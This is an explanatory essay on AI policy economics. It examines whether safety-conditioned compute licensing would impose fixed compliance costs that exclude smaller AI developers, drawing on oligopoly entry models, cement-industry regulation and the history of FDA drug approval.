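# Fixed compliance costs of AI safety licensing as a barrier to entry for smaller developers

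## What would a safety-conditioned compute licence require, and of whom?

Under proposed AI safety licensing, a company would have to meet safety requirements to get a government's permission to build or release the most capable AI systems. Supporters note that governments already regulate drugs, aircraft and power generation this way. Critics reply that much of the cost of qualifying would be the same for small and large companies. They argue that a licence meant to protect the public would therefore also protect the industry's current leaders by creating a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that keeps out firms that would otherwise enter a market.

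A safety-conditioned compute licence, one form of AI safety licensing, would let a developer use more than a set amount of computing power only if it met safety requirements. The burden on a smaller developer, meaning one with far less money than the companies at the frontier, would depend on what those requirements were and how much computing power a developer could use without a licence.

### Compute, training runs and FLOP

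Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A FLOP count measures the total work in a run, not its speed. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

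Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold at which extra duties begin. Regulators like compute because they can calculate it before training starts, whereas a model's dangerous abilities often become apparent only afterwards. But compute is a rough proxy. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the compute spent running it, so a training-compute threshold may soon be out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

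### Disclosure, registration, audit and licence

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main American proposals into four kinds of rule. Under a disclosure rule, a developer publishes information about its systems or practices. Under a registration rule, it files details with the government, usually pays a fee, and can then go ahead. In an audit, the company's own staff, a customer or an independent outsider checks that a system performs as claimed or that the developer meets a standard. A licence permits something the law otherwise forbids, and officials grant it after reviewing the applicant.

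Disclosure, audit and licensing requirements differ in what happens when a firm short of money falls behind. A developer that misses a disclosure deadline or fails an audit can often keep working while it fixes the problem, though it risks a penalty, whereas a developer without a licence cannot start. Guha and colleagues stress that these categories overlap, since a disclosure duty that is expensive enough to meet works like a licence or a ban, and many registers admit only applicants whom an official has approved.

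### Tying the permission to compute

A government could withhold compute at several points, of which the sale of chips is the bluntest. Belfield would let companies build up large concentrations of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight of their frontier training runs.

Most smaller developers rent their computing power, which makes the cloud provider the natural gatekeeper. The model is the *know your customer* rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that providers could check customers' compliance with safety rules before giving them access to advanced compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to refuse unverified customers any compute above the threshold. Providers can already limit or cut off a customer's compute, according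 to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), but the US government would need new legal powers to make them do so when a developer broke a safety rule.

The chip itself could also enforce the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that could not take part in a very large training run without a cryptographic licence, which an authority would issue once the developer had passed an audit. The licence would expire, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which each licence key unlocks a fixed number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key.

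A legal cap on total compute also raises the question of who gets a share, and it need not involve safety conditions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues that would cap compute and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. Under that system, a small developer that planned to use less compute would buy fewer permits and pay less, whereas the cost of meeting a licence's requirements, which apply to every applicant, would not fall in the same way.

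Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a mixture of the two. Developers of high-stakes models would hold tradable permits, and those with stronger safeguards, as judged by independent evaluators, would need fewer permits per unit of compute. The evaluation is still a fixed cost, even though the scheme seems less strict than a yes-or-no licence, so the discount favours developers that train the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluation costs $5 million and a good result cuts the permits a developer needs by a fifth. A developer facing a permit bill of $100 million would save $20 million, so it would pay for the evaluation. One facing a bill of $10 million would save only $2 million, so it would skip the evaluation and pay the higher rate.

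### The proposals that come closest

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known case for licensing, suggests that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. A deployment licence alone could miss some risks, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use their models internally for months, and some models may never go on sale. To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The proposal uses compute only as a first way of identifying frontier models, so it would license models or developers more than compute.

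Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and say it might be excessive for the systems of 2023. They also warn that the requirements must not burden new entrants too much, and suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Three of the paper's first six authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the warning came partly from people at incumbents (firms already established when a rule arrives).

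Belfield's scheme comes closer to a true compute licence, because developers that refuse to comply lose access to chips. It would start with duties to notify the government and expand in stages. Developers could first have to give notice of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain prior approval. They would report on their security at first and later have to meet set standards. Data centres would supply usage reports and later admit inspectors, and regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released.

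He sees little risk that licensing would exclude smaller developers. He thinks compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs, though he gives no figure. He also expects a frontier run to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which he thinks no start-up, academic group or open-source project could raise, so the price of chips would exclude them before a licence did. This argument holds as long as the threshold rises with the frontier, as he intends. If a legislature fixed the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, cheaper chips would bring more and more developers above it. Guha and colleagues think the number of systems that meet licensing criteria is unlikely to stay constant or fall.

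Other proposals set different thresholds. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators to license developers whose models exceed certain levels of compute and general ability. A 2023 bill from the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only *dominant* platforms, defined by their users and sales. This design would have exempted newcomers, and Guha and colleagues object to that because OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

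Current laws mostly require disclosure or audits and do not license compute. Crossing a compute threshold in the United States or the European Union has meant duties to report, evaluate and monitor incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Center for American Progress calls the US government's current review of new models a de facto licensing system, but that review controls the release of models, not the compute behind them. A full American regime that licensed hardware and the creation and release of models would probably need substantial new legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

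### The conditions, and what each one attaches to

No statute lists the conditions, but the proposals overlap enough to suggest a likely set. Most of the items below appear in Anderljung and colleagues, in Belfield or in both. The waiting period is included because reviewing a licence application takes time. The last column shows which costs a company incurs once, however many models it trains, and which recur with every model.

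| Condition | What the developer does | Paid per company or per model |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to a bad result | Company, with regular revisions |
| Risk assessment before training | Makes a documented case that the planned run is acceptably safe | Model |
| Internal evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and for whether the model reliably does what its users intend | Both: staff and test suites per company, the testing itself per model |
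| External evaluations | Gives outside experts access to the model and time to probe it | Model, and again after major updates |
| Protection of model weights | Defends the trained parameters against thieves, including insiders | Mostly company |
| Audits | Opens its procedures and records to an outside checker | Mostly company, at intervals |
| Incident reports | Keeps a register and tells the regulator about serious events | Company, though reports multiply with use |
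| Waiting period | Holds back a run or a release until the regulator decides | Model |

Hardly any of this grows in proportion to the size of the model. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes about the same expert time whether the model cost ten million dollars to train or a billion. The per-model items are therefore also fixed costs, in the sense that they rise with the number of models and not with the compute used for each. A company that trains one enormous model a year pays them once, while a company that releases a new mid-sized model every two months pays them six times if each model is over the threshold.

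Some per-model requirements would recur as a model is developed and updated. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to test partway through training as well as at the end, to repeat the risk assessment when important new information about a model appears, and to let outsiders assess proposed changes before they take effect. Guha and colleagues see frequent updates as a particular difficulty for licensing, because the regulator has to decide which changes are large enough to need new permission. A strict rule would be hardest on developers that improve their products in small steps.

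Security is the most demanding company-wide requirement. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, which would probably stop criminal gangs or a hostile insider. He expects the requirement to rise towards SL4 and SL5, which deal with attacks by states. A new company would have to build these defences before it had anything to sell.

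Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether the licence should cover the activity or the company. Under a company licence, the regulator would approve a developer's methods and then check on them from time to time, so some costs would not recur with each model. This would help a developer with many models but make little difference to one that plans a single training run.

### Four kinds of smaller developer

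*Smaller developer* covers organisations with almost nothing in common except that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have more money. At least four kinds need separating.

A well-funded entrant aiming at the frontier would need the licence itself and have to meet every condition on the list. The cost of compliance may seem modest relative to its large training budget, but it must pay with investors' money, before it has revenue and without knowing whether the regulator will approve its application. For this developer, the issue is whether the licence adds enough cost, delay and risk to deter investors.

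A mid-sized open-weight developer trains its own models with a fraction of the compute used at the frontier and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Whether it needs a licence depends on where the compute threshold is set. If it does, the licence's conditions may be a bigger problem than its cost. For a model with some severe risks and some safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues list safeguards such as identity checks on users, limits on further training and close monitoring, none of which a developer can enforce once the weights are public. A licence requiring them could therefore prohibit open-weight release, which no subsidy would fix. Guha and colleagues note that open release lets outsiders find flaws the developer missed, so prohibiting it would also remove a safety benefit.

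Start-ups that adapt other companies' models would not normally need a licence, because somebody else carried out the large training run. Licensing would still affect them through the prices and choice of models that licensed suppliers offer. They could need a licence themselves, however, if the law counted the compute used to train the original model. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for strict limits on AI, defines a model's training compute as everything that went into it, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). On that definition, a start-up that spends 10²² FLOP adapting a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has made a model above the threshold, though it added only one ten-thousandth of the original compute. A sensible statute would count only the new compute, or let the original licence cover adaptations.

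A licence for frontier training runs would not apply to university groups, which work far below the thresholds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an exception, a version in which chips need a current licence even for general use, so a laboratory with a few such chips would need one too. Indirect harm is more likely. Guha and colleagues observe that much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic research and from open models. A university group that needs no licence would still lose the models it studies if open-weight developers stopped publishing them.

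## Why would a cost that is the same for everyone keep smaller firms out?

A large developer can spread the cost of a licence over more sales than a small one, but this does not always keep smaller firms out. Small restaurants have to pass kitchen inspections too, and new ones open all the time. Whether a fixed cost keeps firms out depends on how large it is relative to the other costs of entry and to what an entrant can hope to earn.

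### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

A variable cost rises with output. An AI developer that answers twice as many queries pays for roughly twice the computing power. A fixed cost stays the same however much the firm produces, and a sunk cost is one that the firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Many costs are both fixed and sunk, but some are only fixed. For example, a firm that can cancel its office lease at any time pays a fixed rent but has little sunk cost.

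In *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, Schmalensee (2004) explains why sunk costs matter more for entry than costs a firm can recover. If a firm could recover its whole entry cost when it left, it could enter whenever incumbents charged too much, take some of their profit and leave when prices fell. The threat of this hit-and-run entry would hold prices down even where fixed costs were high. If the cost is sunk, an entrant that fails loses the money.

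Licence costs would be mostly sunk. A developer that fails can sell its chips, but not its old safety assessments and audit reports. Compliance costs can therefore deter entry more than hardware costs of the same size.

### Is it a barrier if incumbents paid it too?

Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about what counts as a barrier to entry. In a 1956 book, Joe Bain defined it as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. He counted large capital requirements and economies of scale (a cost per unit that falls as output grows) as barriers because he found them in industries with high profits. George Stigler replied in 1968 that a barrier is a cost that new firms must bear and existing firms do not.

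Under Stigler's definition, a licence that costs every developer $10 million is not a barrier to entry, but it would become one if the law exempted companies already training large models. Under Bain's definition, the same licence is a barrier if it lets incumbents raise prices without attracting new competitors.

The disagreement has affected court rulings. In *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, McAfee and Mialon (2004) describe a 1984 American case in which the court treated the need for large capital spending as an important barrier. Two years later, another court used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry. McAfee and Mialon suggest separate names for the two ideas. An *economic* barrier is a cost that only entrants face, which is Stigler's definition, and an *antitrust* barrier is a cost that harms society by delaying entry. A licence that costs every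 firm the same could be an antitrust barrier without being an economic one.

Bain's definition is more useful for predicting how many developers would remain under a licensing requirement. Schmalensee shows why with a simple model in which the number of entrants depends only on the entrant's own sunk cost. A company considering entry in 2030 compares its expected profit with what it would have to spend. An incumbent's spending on its licence in 2027 may matter for fairness, but it does not change that comparison.

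### How many firms fit in a market

The standard way to quantify this is a model that the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total output. The derivation below follows *Static Models of Oligopoly*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business.

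Suppose the price is p = 1 − X/S, where X is the total output of all firms. S is the size of the market, measured as the amount buyers would take if the product were free. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter and nothing for each unit it produces.

1. A firm that produces x units earns x(1 − X/S), before subtracting F.
2. One more unit brings in the current price, but it also lowers the price of every unit the firm already sells. The firm stops expanding when these effects balance, which happens when 1 − X/S − x/S = 0.
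3. With N identical firms, X equals Nx. Each firm then produces S/(N + 1), and the price is 1/(N + 1).
4. Multiplying output by price, each firm earns S/(N + 1)².
5. Firms keep entering while these earnings cover F. Setting S/(N + 1)² equal to F gives the number of firms that the market supports:

N = √(S/F) − 1

The result is rounded down because a fraction of a firm cannot enter. N + 1 grows with the square root of market size, so the market must quadruple for N + 1 to double. Each new firm lowers the price for all of them, so the next one needs a bigger market to cover its costs.

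Only the ratio of S to F matters. A licence that costs L raises the entry cost from F to F + L, which divides N + 1 by √(1 + L/F). The licence's effect therefore depends on how large L is relative to F. Two invented markets illustrate this. If the highest price any buyer would pay is $1, S can be given in dollars, though actual sales are much smaller than S.

| | High entry cost | Low entry cost |
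|---|---|---|
| Market size, S | $105 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Entry cost without a licence, F | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Firms without a licence | 9 | 9 |
| Entry cost with a $10 million licence | $1.01 billion | $30 million |
| √(S/F) − 1 with the licence | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Firms with the licence | 9 | 7 |

In the first market, the licence adds 1% to the cost of entry, and all nine firms stay. In the second, it adds 50%, and the market can support only seven of the nine firms. The price there rises by 25%, from 10 cents to 12.5 cents.

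Rounding the number of firms to a whole number accounts for part of this result. In the first market, each of the nine firms earns $1.05 billion before its entry cost, so a licence of up to $50 million would drive none of them out. If S were exactly $100 billion, the ninth firm would only break even, and a licence at any price would drive it out. In the second market, the ninth firm leaves once the licence costs more than $1 million. Without rounding, N + 1 falls by about 0.5% in the first market and 18% in the second.

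A company that aims to train frontier models may be in a market like the first, depending on how large training budgets are compared with the cost of a licence. A mid-sized open-weight developer is more likely to be in the second, if the threshold is low enough to cover it.

### Which firm leaves?

The firms in this model are identical, so it shows how many survive but not which ones. To see why the smaller firm usually exits first, suppose two firms share a market with S = $1 billion. The larger has no variable costs, while the smaller pays 30 cents for each unit it makes. AUEB's formulas for two firms with unequal costs imply that the larger sells about three-quarters of the output and earns $188 million, while the smaller earns $18 million.

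Now the government requires a licence that costs each firm $20 million. The smaller firm would lose money by paying, so it leaves the market. The larger firm pays, becomes a monopolist and raises the price from 43 cents to 50 cents. It earns $250 million, or $230 million after paying for the licence, which is $42 million more than before.

Fewer firms can still be better for society in this kind of model. A newcomer wins part of its sales from existing firms, so its profit overstates what it adds to total welfare. In AUEB's example, where S is 64 times F, seven firms enter, although total welfare would be highest with three. But the calculation assumes all firms sell the same product. A small developer that offers something new, or publishes weights that others can build on, adds value that the model leaves out. Schmalensee also points out that American competition policy aims to protect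 consumers, who do better in these models when more firms enter.

### Finance, refusal, lobbying and trust

The formula assumes that any firm expecting to cover its costs can raise the money. In practice, a start-up depends on investors, while an incumbent can pay out of revenue. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Kalmenovitz, 2023) used administrative data to estimate what federal paperwork rules cost individual American companies. Companies facing higher costs invested less and hired fewer people. The effects were especially strong for firms that were short of finance and for those whose investments were hard to reverse, and a new AI developer could easily fall into both groups.

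The regulator may also refuse the license. Suppose a start-up must spend $100 million on staff and early research, and $10 million on its application, before it gets a decision. If approval were certain, it would need to expect at least $110 million in later earnings. With a one-in-five chance of refusal, it would need to expect at least $137.5 million if approved, because it would earn nothing if refused. The risk of refusal adds $27.5 million, almost three times the cost of the application. McAfee and Mialon add that sunk costs and uncertainty reinforce each other. A firm that waits will learn more about the market and still have its money, so it may delay entry even when its prospects are good.

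Incumbents may also push for expensive rules because the rules would raise their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman first modelled this strategy formally in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). It is more credible than selling at a loss to bankrupt a competitor, can become profitable sooner, and can work even if the rival stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory was mostly about variable costs such as wages. A licence would mainly raise fixed costs, which hurt a rival by making it unprofitable to enter the market or stay in it.

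In the American tobacco industry, for example, the loudest supporter of the bill that became the tobacco control law of 2009 was Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. Critics called the bill, which imposed testing, reporting and advertising rules on every manufacturer, the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Larger American firms are significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules when those rules raise fixed costs, according to a ProMarket article on research by Macedoni and Weinberger (2024). They observe that economists usually assume firms oppose tougher product standards. A firm's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is bad, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

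A licence can also help newcomers. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) suggests that health rules for restaurants could make customers more willing to try new and smaller places. A hospital choosing an AI supplier has a similar problem, because it cannot easily check whether an unknown developer's model is safe. If the developer had a licence, the hospital would know that somebody had checked, which would help an unknown company more than a famous one.

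In the model, this would increase S. To keep nine firms in the low-cost market after the $10 million licence, S would have to rise from $2.1 billion to $3 billion, or 43%. That is a lot to expect from trust alone, although the high-cost market would need no increase. A voluntary certificate could also reassure buyers without shutting out firms that lacked one.

### What a compute cap changes

Under a licence without a compute cap, an unlicensed developer can still buy as much compute as it likes, provided each training run stays below the threshold. A cap could remove that option. If it covers all large-scale compute and only licence holders may have a share, a firm without a licence cannot buy any of that compute, whatever it offers to pay.

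When total compute is capped, an excluded developer's share also passes to its rivals. Suppose a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year is divided equally among ten developers. If one loses its licence, the other nine each get 11% more compute. If three lose theirs, the remaining seven each get 43% more. Total compute does not fall, so excluding a developer makes the industry safer only to the extent that the remaining developers use the compute more safely. Every licence holder also has a direct interest in seeing others refused. Without a cap, this incentive is weaker because a company that wants more compute can buy it.

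Scarcity would make the licence valuable. If a unit of compute cost $1 to supply but developers would pay $1.50 for it under the cap, a licence to buy a billion units at cost would be worth $500 million, and the $10 million spent on qualifying would hardly matter. Investors might be glad to lend a start-up the money, provided that new licence holders received a share of the capped compute.

The outcome for small developers would then depend mostly on how the government divided the compute. Equal shares for all licence holders would favour newcomers. Shares based on past use would leave a newcomer with nothing, even if it met every safety condition. In an auction, the government would receive the $500 million, and a start-up would have to bid against companies that might pay extra to keep compute away from it.

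### The price of a new cement plant

The cement industry is very different from AI, but it shows how a fixed cost affected an industry with few firms and expensive plants. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required every new cement plant to get environmental certification. Industry sources put the cost at $5 million to $10 million per plant. Existing plants paid a similar amount for operating permits but did not need the certification required of new plants.

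Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied two decades of data on American plants. He first described when firms entered, expanded or closed in each regional market, then estimated the costs that would explain those decisions. New entries fell from 15 in the years before 1990 to four afterwards. He estimated that the average sunk cost of entry rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million.

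In the Cournot formula, a 22% increase in F would reduce a market that could only just support four firms to three. Ryan's model is far more detailed but gives similar results. He simulated a typical regional market that began with two firms and had room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market had four firms for 78 of the 200 simulated periods, compared with 132 at the lower cost. The average price rose by about 2%. The largest incumbent's profit rose by 6%, or $33 million, which would more than pay for its own permit. He estimated the loss to cement buyers and producers nationwide at $810 million or more, not counting the benefits of cleaner air.

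The estimated increase in the cost of entry is at least four times the cost of certification. Delay and uncertainty could explain some of the gap. If they do, an accountant's estimate of a licence's cost would greatly understate how much it deters entry. But the estimated increase is inferred from how rarely firms entered, so anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would also raise it. It is also imprecise, with a standard error about half as large as the increase.

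Ryan warns that tradable pollution rights, which let an industry meet a limit at the lowest cost, may also make it easier for large firms to use their market power. Tradable permits under a compute cap could have the same drawback.

### Who spends most on compliance?

If the costs of regulation were mostly fixed, the smallest firms would spend the largest share of their money on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this for the whole American economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They identified 829 tasks that involved complying with regulation, out of 19,636 in a government database of occupations, and used them to estimate how much of each job was compliance work. A compliance officer spends about 34% of the working day on such work by their measure.

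They then combined these figures with official data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that went to compliance. That share averaged 1.34% under their strictest definition and 3.33% under a broad one that included tax work.

The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was highest for firms with about 500 employees, 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. The pattern held when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they added the cost of equipment. It was weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

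The researchers think the share rises with size below 500 employees because many rules exempt small firms or are less strict for them, which can also give firms a reason to stay below a threshold. Above 500, they think the share falls because larger firms can spread fixed costs more widely. Large firms hire specialists who do the work more efficiently, and the part of compliance spending that goes to specialists is almost three times as large at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. The researchers also considered whether inspectors might leave small firms alone, but found no sign that this mattered much.

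For AI licensing, this suggests that a mid-sized developer could be worse off than a very small one, because it would be large enough to need a licence but too small to spread the cost. The 500-employee figure does not apply to AI developers, since one with a small staff can have an enormous compute bill. Trebbi and colleagues also measured the running costs of existing firms without separating out the one-off cost of setting up a compliance system, which would matter most to a new entrant. A firm that never opened because of that cost would not appear in their data.

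### Do more rules mean fewer new firms?

Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested whether the growth of federal regulation had caused the decline in the American start-up rate (new workplaces as a share of all workplaces), which fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. They compared 75 industries between 1999 and 2013 using RegData, a database that counts words such as *shall* and *must* in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects.

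They found no significant link between an industry's regulation and its start-up rate, even allowing for a delay of up to two years. The decline was just as visible in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. This is good evidence that federal rules were not the main reason for the national decline, but weaker evidence that rules never deter entry. Within the margin of error, doubling an industry's regulation could have lowered its start-up rate, which averaged 10.6%, by almost one percentage point or raised it by nearly two.

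The measures are also crude. A new branch of an existing chain counts as a start-up, and counting words cannot reliably distinguish rules that add duties from rules that remove them. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData showed an increase in regulation of oil and gas companies after a 2005 law exempted them from environmental rules.

In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards used the same database over a longer period but found that when the restrictions on an industry grew by 10%, its number of small firms fell by about 0.5%, with no similar change in the number of large ones. Both findings could be right, because an industry can lose small firms while workplaces keep opening at the usual rate, particularly if large companies own many of the new ones.

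Neither study isolates the effect of rules that a firm must satisfy before it can start, such as a licensing requirement. Most federal regulatory text applies to businesses that are already open. Comparisons between countries come closer to isolating that effect, and Goldschlag and Tabarrok acknowledge that several have found less entry where the rules for starting a business are stricter. They think those results have little bearing on the United States, where setting up a simple firm cost about 0.5% of average annual income per person, compared with 460% in the Dominican Republic. A safety licence could bring an AI start-up's costs much closer to the Dominican figure, as drug approval does for a small pharmaceutical firm.

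## What did stricter drug approval do to small pharmaceutical firms?

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence for it, so drug approval is one of the closest existing parallels to an AI safety licence. Congress made approval much harder to get in 1962, and economists have since compared the industry before and after the change. Most agree that small firms lost ground, but they disagree about how much of the loss the law caused.

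### What the 1962 amendments added

Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and approval was automatic if the agency did not object within 60 days. After thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, was found to cause severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, described in Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976). The amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove a drug's efficacy (that it works for the condition it is meant to treat) as well as its safety. Before testing a drug on people, a company also had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials, and the FDA could stop a trial it thought too risky.

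Proving efficacy takes clinical trials, and the number of patients required depends on the drug, not on the size of the company. Suppose half of all patients recover without a new drug, and researchers want to show that 60% recover with it. By the usual statistical standards, they need nearly 400 patients in each of two groups, because in a smaller trial a difference that small could easily be missed or arise by chance. If the drug raised recovery to 70%, about 90 patients per group would be enough.

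Companies also pay to test drugs that fail. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market. After 1962 fewer than one in ten did, according to estimates collected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978). If every drug costs the same to test, a company pays for about three sets of trials per approved drug at the old rate and more than ten at the new one. By one estimate in the paper, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972.

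### Did the law cause the fall in new drugs?

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known early study in 1973. He found that companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib. To estimate how much of the drop the law caused, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, forecast how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, and attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to them.

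The fall in new drugs would not matter much if the missing drugs did not work. Using the judgements of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, Peltzman found that at most about 10% of new drugs had been ineffective before 1962, and that the share was about the same afterwards. FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady, but the agency could not settle which drugs were important. Grabowski shows that the number of important drugs introduced in 1959 ranged from 4 to 21 across four FDA assessments made between 1971 and 1974.

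It is harder to attribute the whole gap to the law. Grabowski and his co-authors list several other possible causes. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easier research opportunities. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, regardless of the law. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted much of it anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. Peltzman based his forecast only on demand, so he attributed the effects of all these causes to the amendments. He also counted drugs, not companies, so we can infer little about small firms from his results.

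### Fewer firms with new drugs

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies the new drugs came from. They measured each company's innovation by the sales of its new drugs in their first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs introduced | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
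| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest firms' share of all prescription drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

Between the first period and the last, new-drug sales rose from about $290 million to $350 million at the four largest firms and fell by 60% at all the others combined. Grabowski and Vernon think large firms could better bear the higher costs and risks. Most of the leading innovators also had foreign operations, so they could test and sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA. In the early 1960s, two-thirds of the American discoveries that went on sale in Britain were already available in the United States. By 1972–74, nearly two-thirds either reached Britain first or were not available in the United States.

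The number of firms fell partly because there were fewer drugs. But if the 76 drugs of 1967–71 had been divided at random among the original 51 firms, about 40 firms would have had at least one. Only 23 did, so something was favouring particular firms.

The share of the four largest firms hardly changed in the first five years after the amendments and then almost doubled, but the table cannot show whether the law caused the increase. A delayed effect is plausible because the FDA's average approval time rose gradually, from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. But with only 76 drugs, a few best-sellers at the largest firms could have produced the same jump.

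### Britain as a comparison

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effect from the other causes. British drug companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had harmed British children, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research spending in the two countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the other causes alone would have produced a threefold fall in the United States too, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their more detailed estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3.

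The estimate may be too low, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British firms that sold drugs in America had to meet American rules too. Both would have made the British decline steeper. But the British figures cover only two years before the amendments, and if those years were unusually good or bad, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the British trends to estimate how the regulation affected American firms of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. He found that smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost, so they apparently benefited from the regulation, as the larger firm did in the two-firm example above.

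This is the most direct evidence from the early studies that a safety rule can help large firms at the expense of small ones, but its strength depends on how well national trends account for the causes the study left out. For example, if expensive new laboratory methods favoured large research departments, small firms would have fallen behind under any law, and a British average would not show it.

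### Why larger firms got faster approvals

Large firms also got their drugs approved sooner. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of the largest companies' drugs but only 15% of small companies' drugs. Most earlier studies looked only at drugs that eventually won approval, which hid more than half of the large firms' advantage.

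Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent support for many economists' assumption that large companies used political influence to get faster approvals. In some tests, companies that spent more on lobbying seemed to get faster approvals, but the link mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many drugs each company had submitted before. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to American election campaigns, got faster approvals than American ones.

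Familiarity with the company explained much more, between 30% and 55% of the large firms' advantage. A company with 30 previous submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one. Carpenter and colleagues argue that approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to the FDA's reputation, so the agency waits until it is confident. It needs less time with a company whose methods it already knows, even if that company's safety record is slightly below average.

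The researchers doubt that experienced companies have an advantage mainly because they write better applications. Previous submissions made more difference for companies that had recently merged, and after a merger the FDA has to get to know the new company even though its staff already know the FDA. The researchers accept that this evidence is not conclusive. Their data also leave out drugs that companies abandoned before applying, so the full disadvantage of small firms may be larger. However, the effect of previous submissions halved after 1992, when companies began to pay fees towards the cost of reviews.

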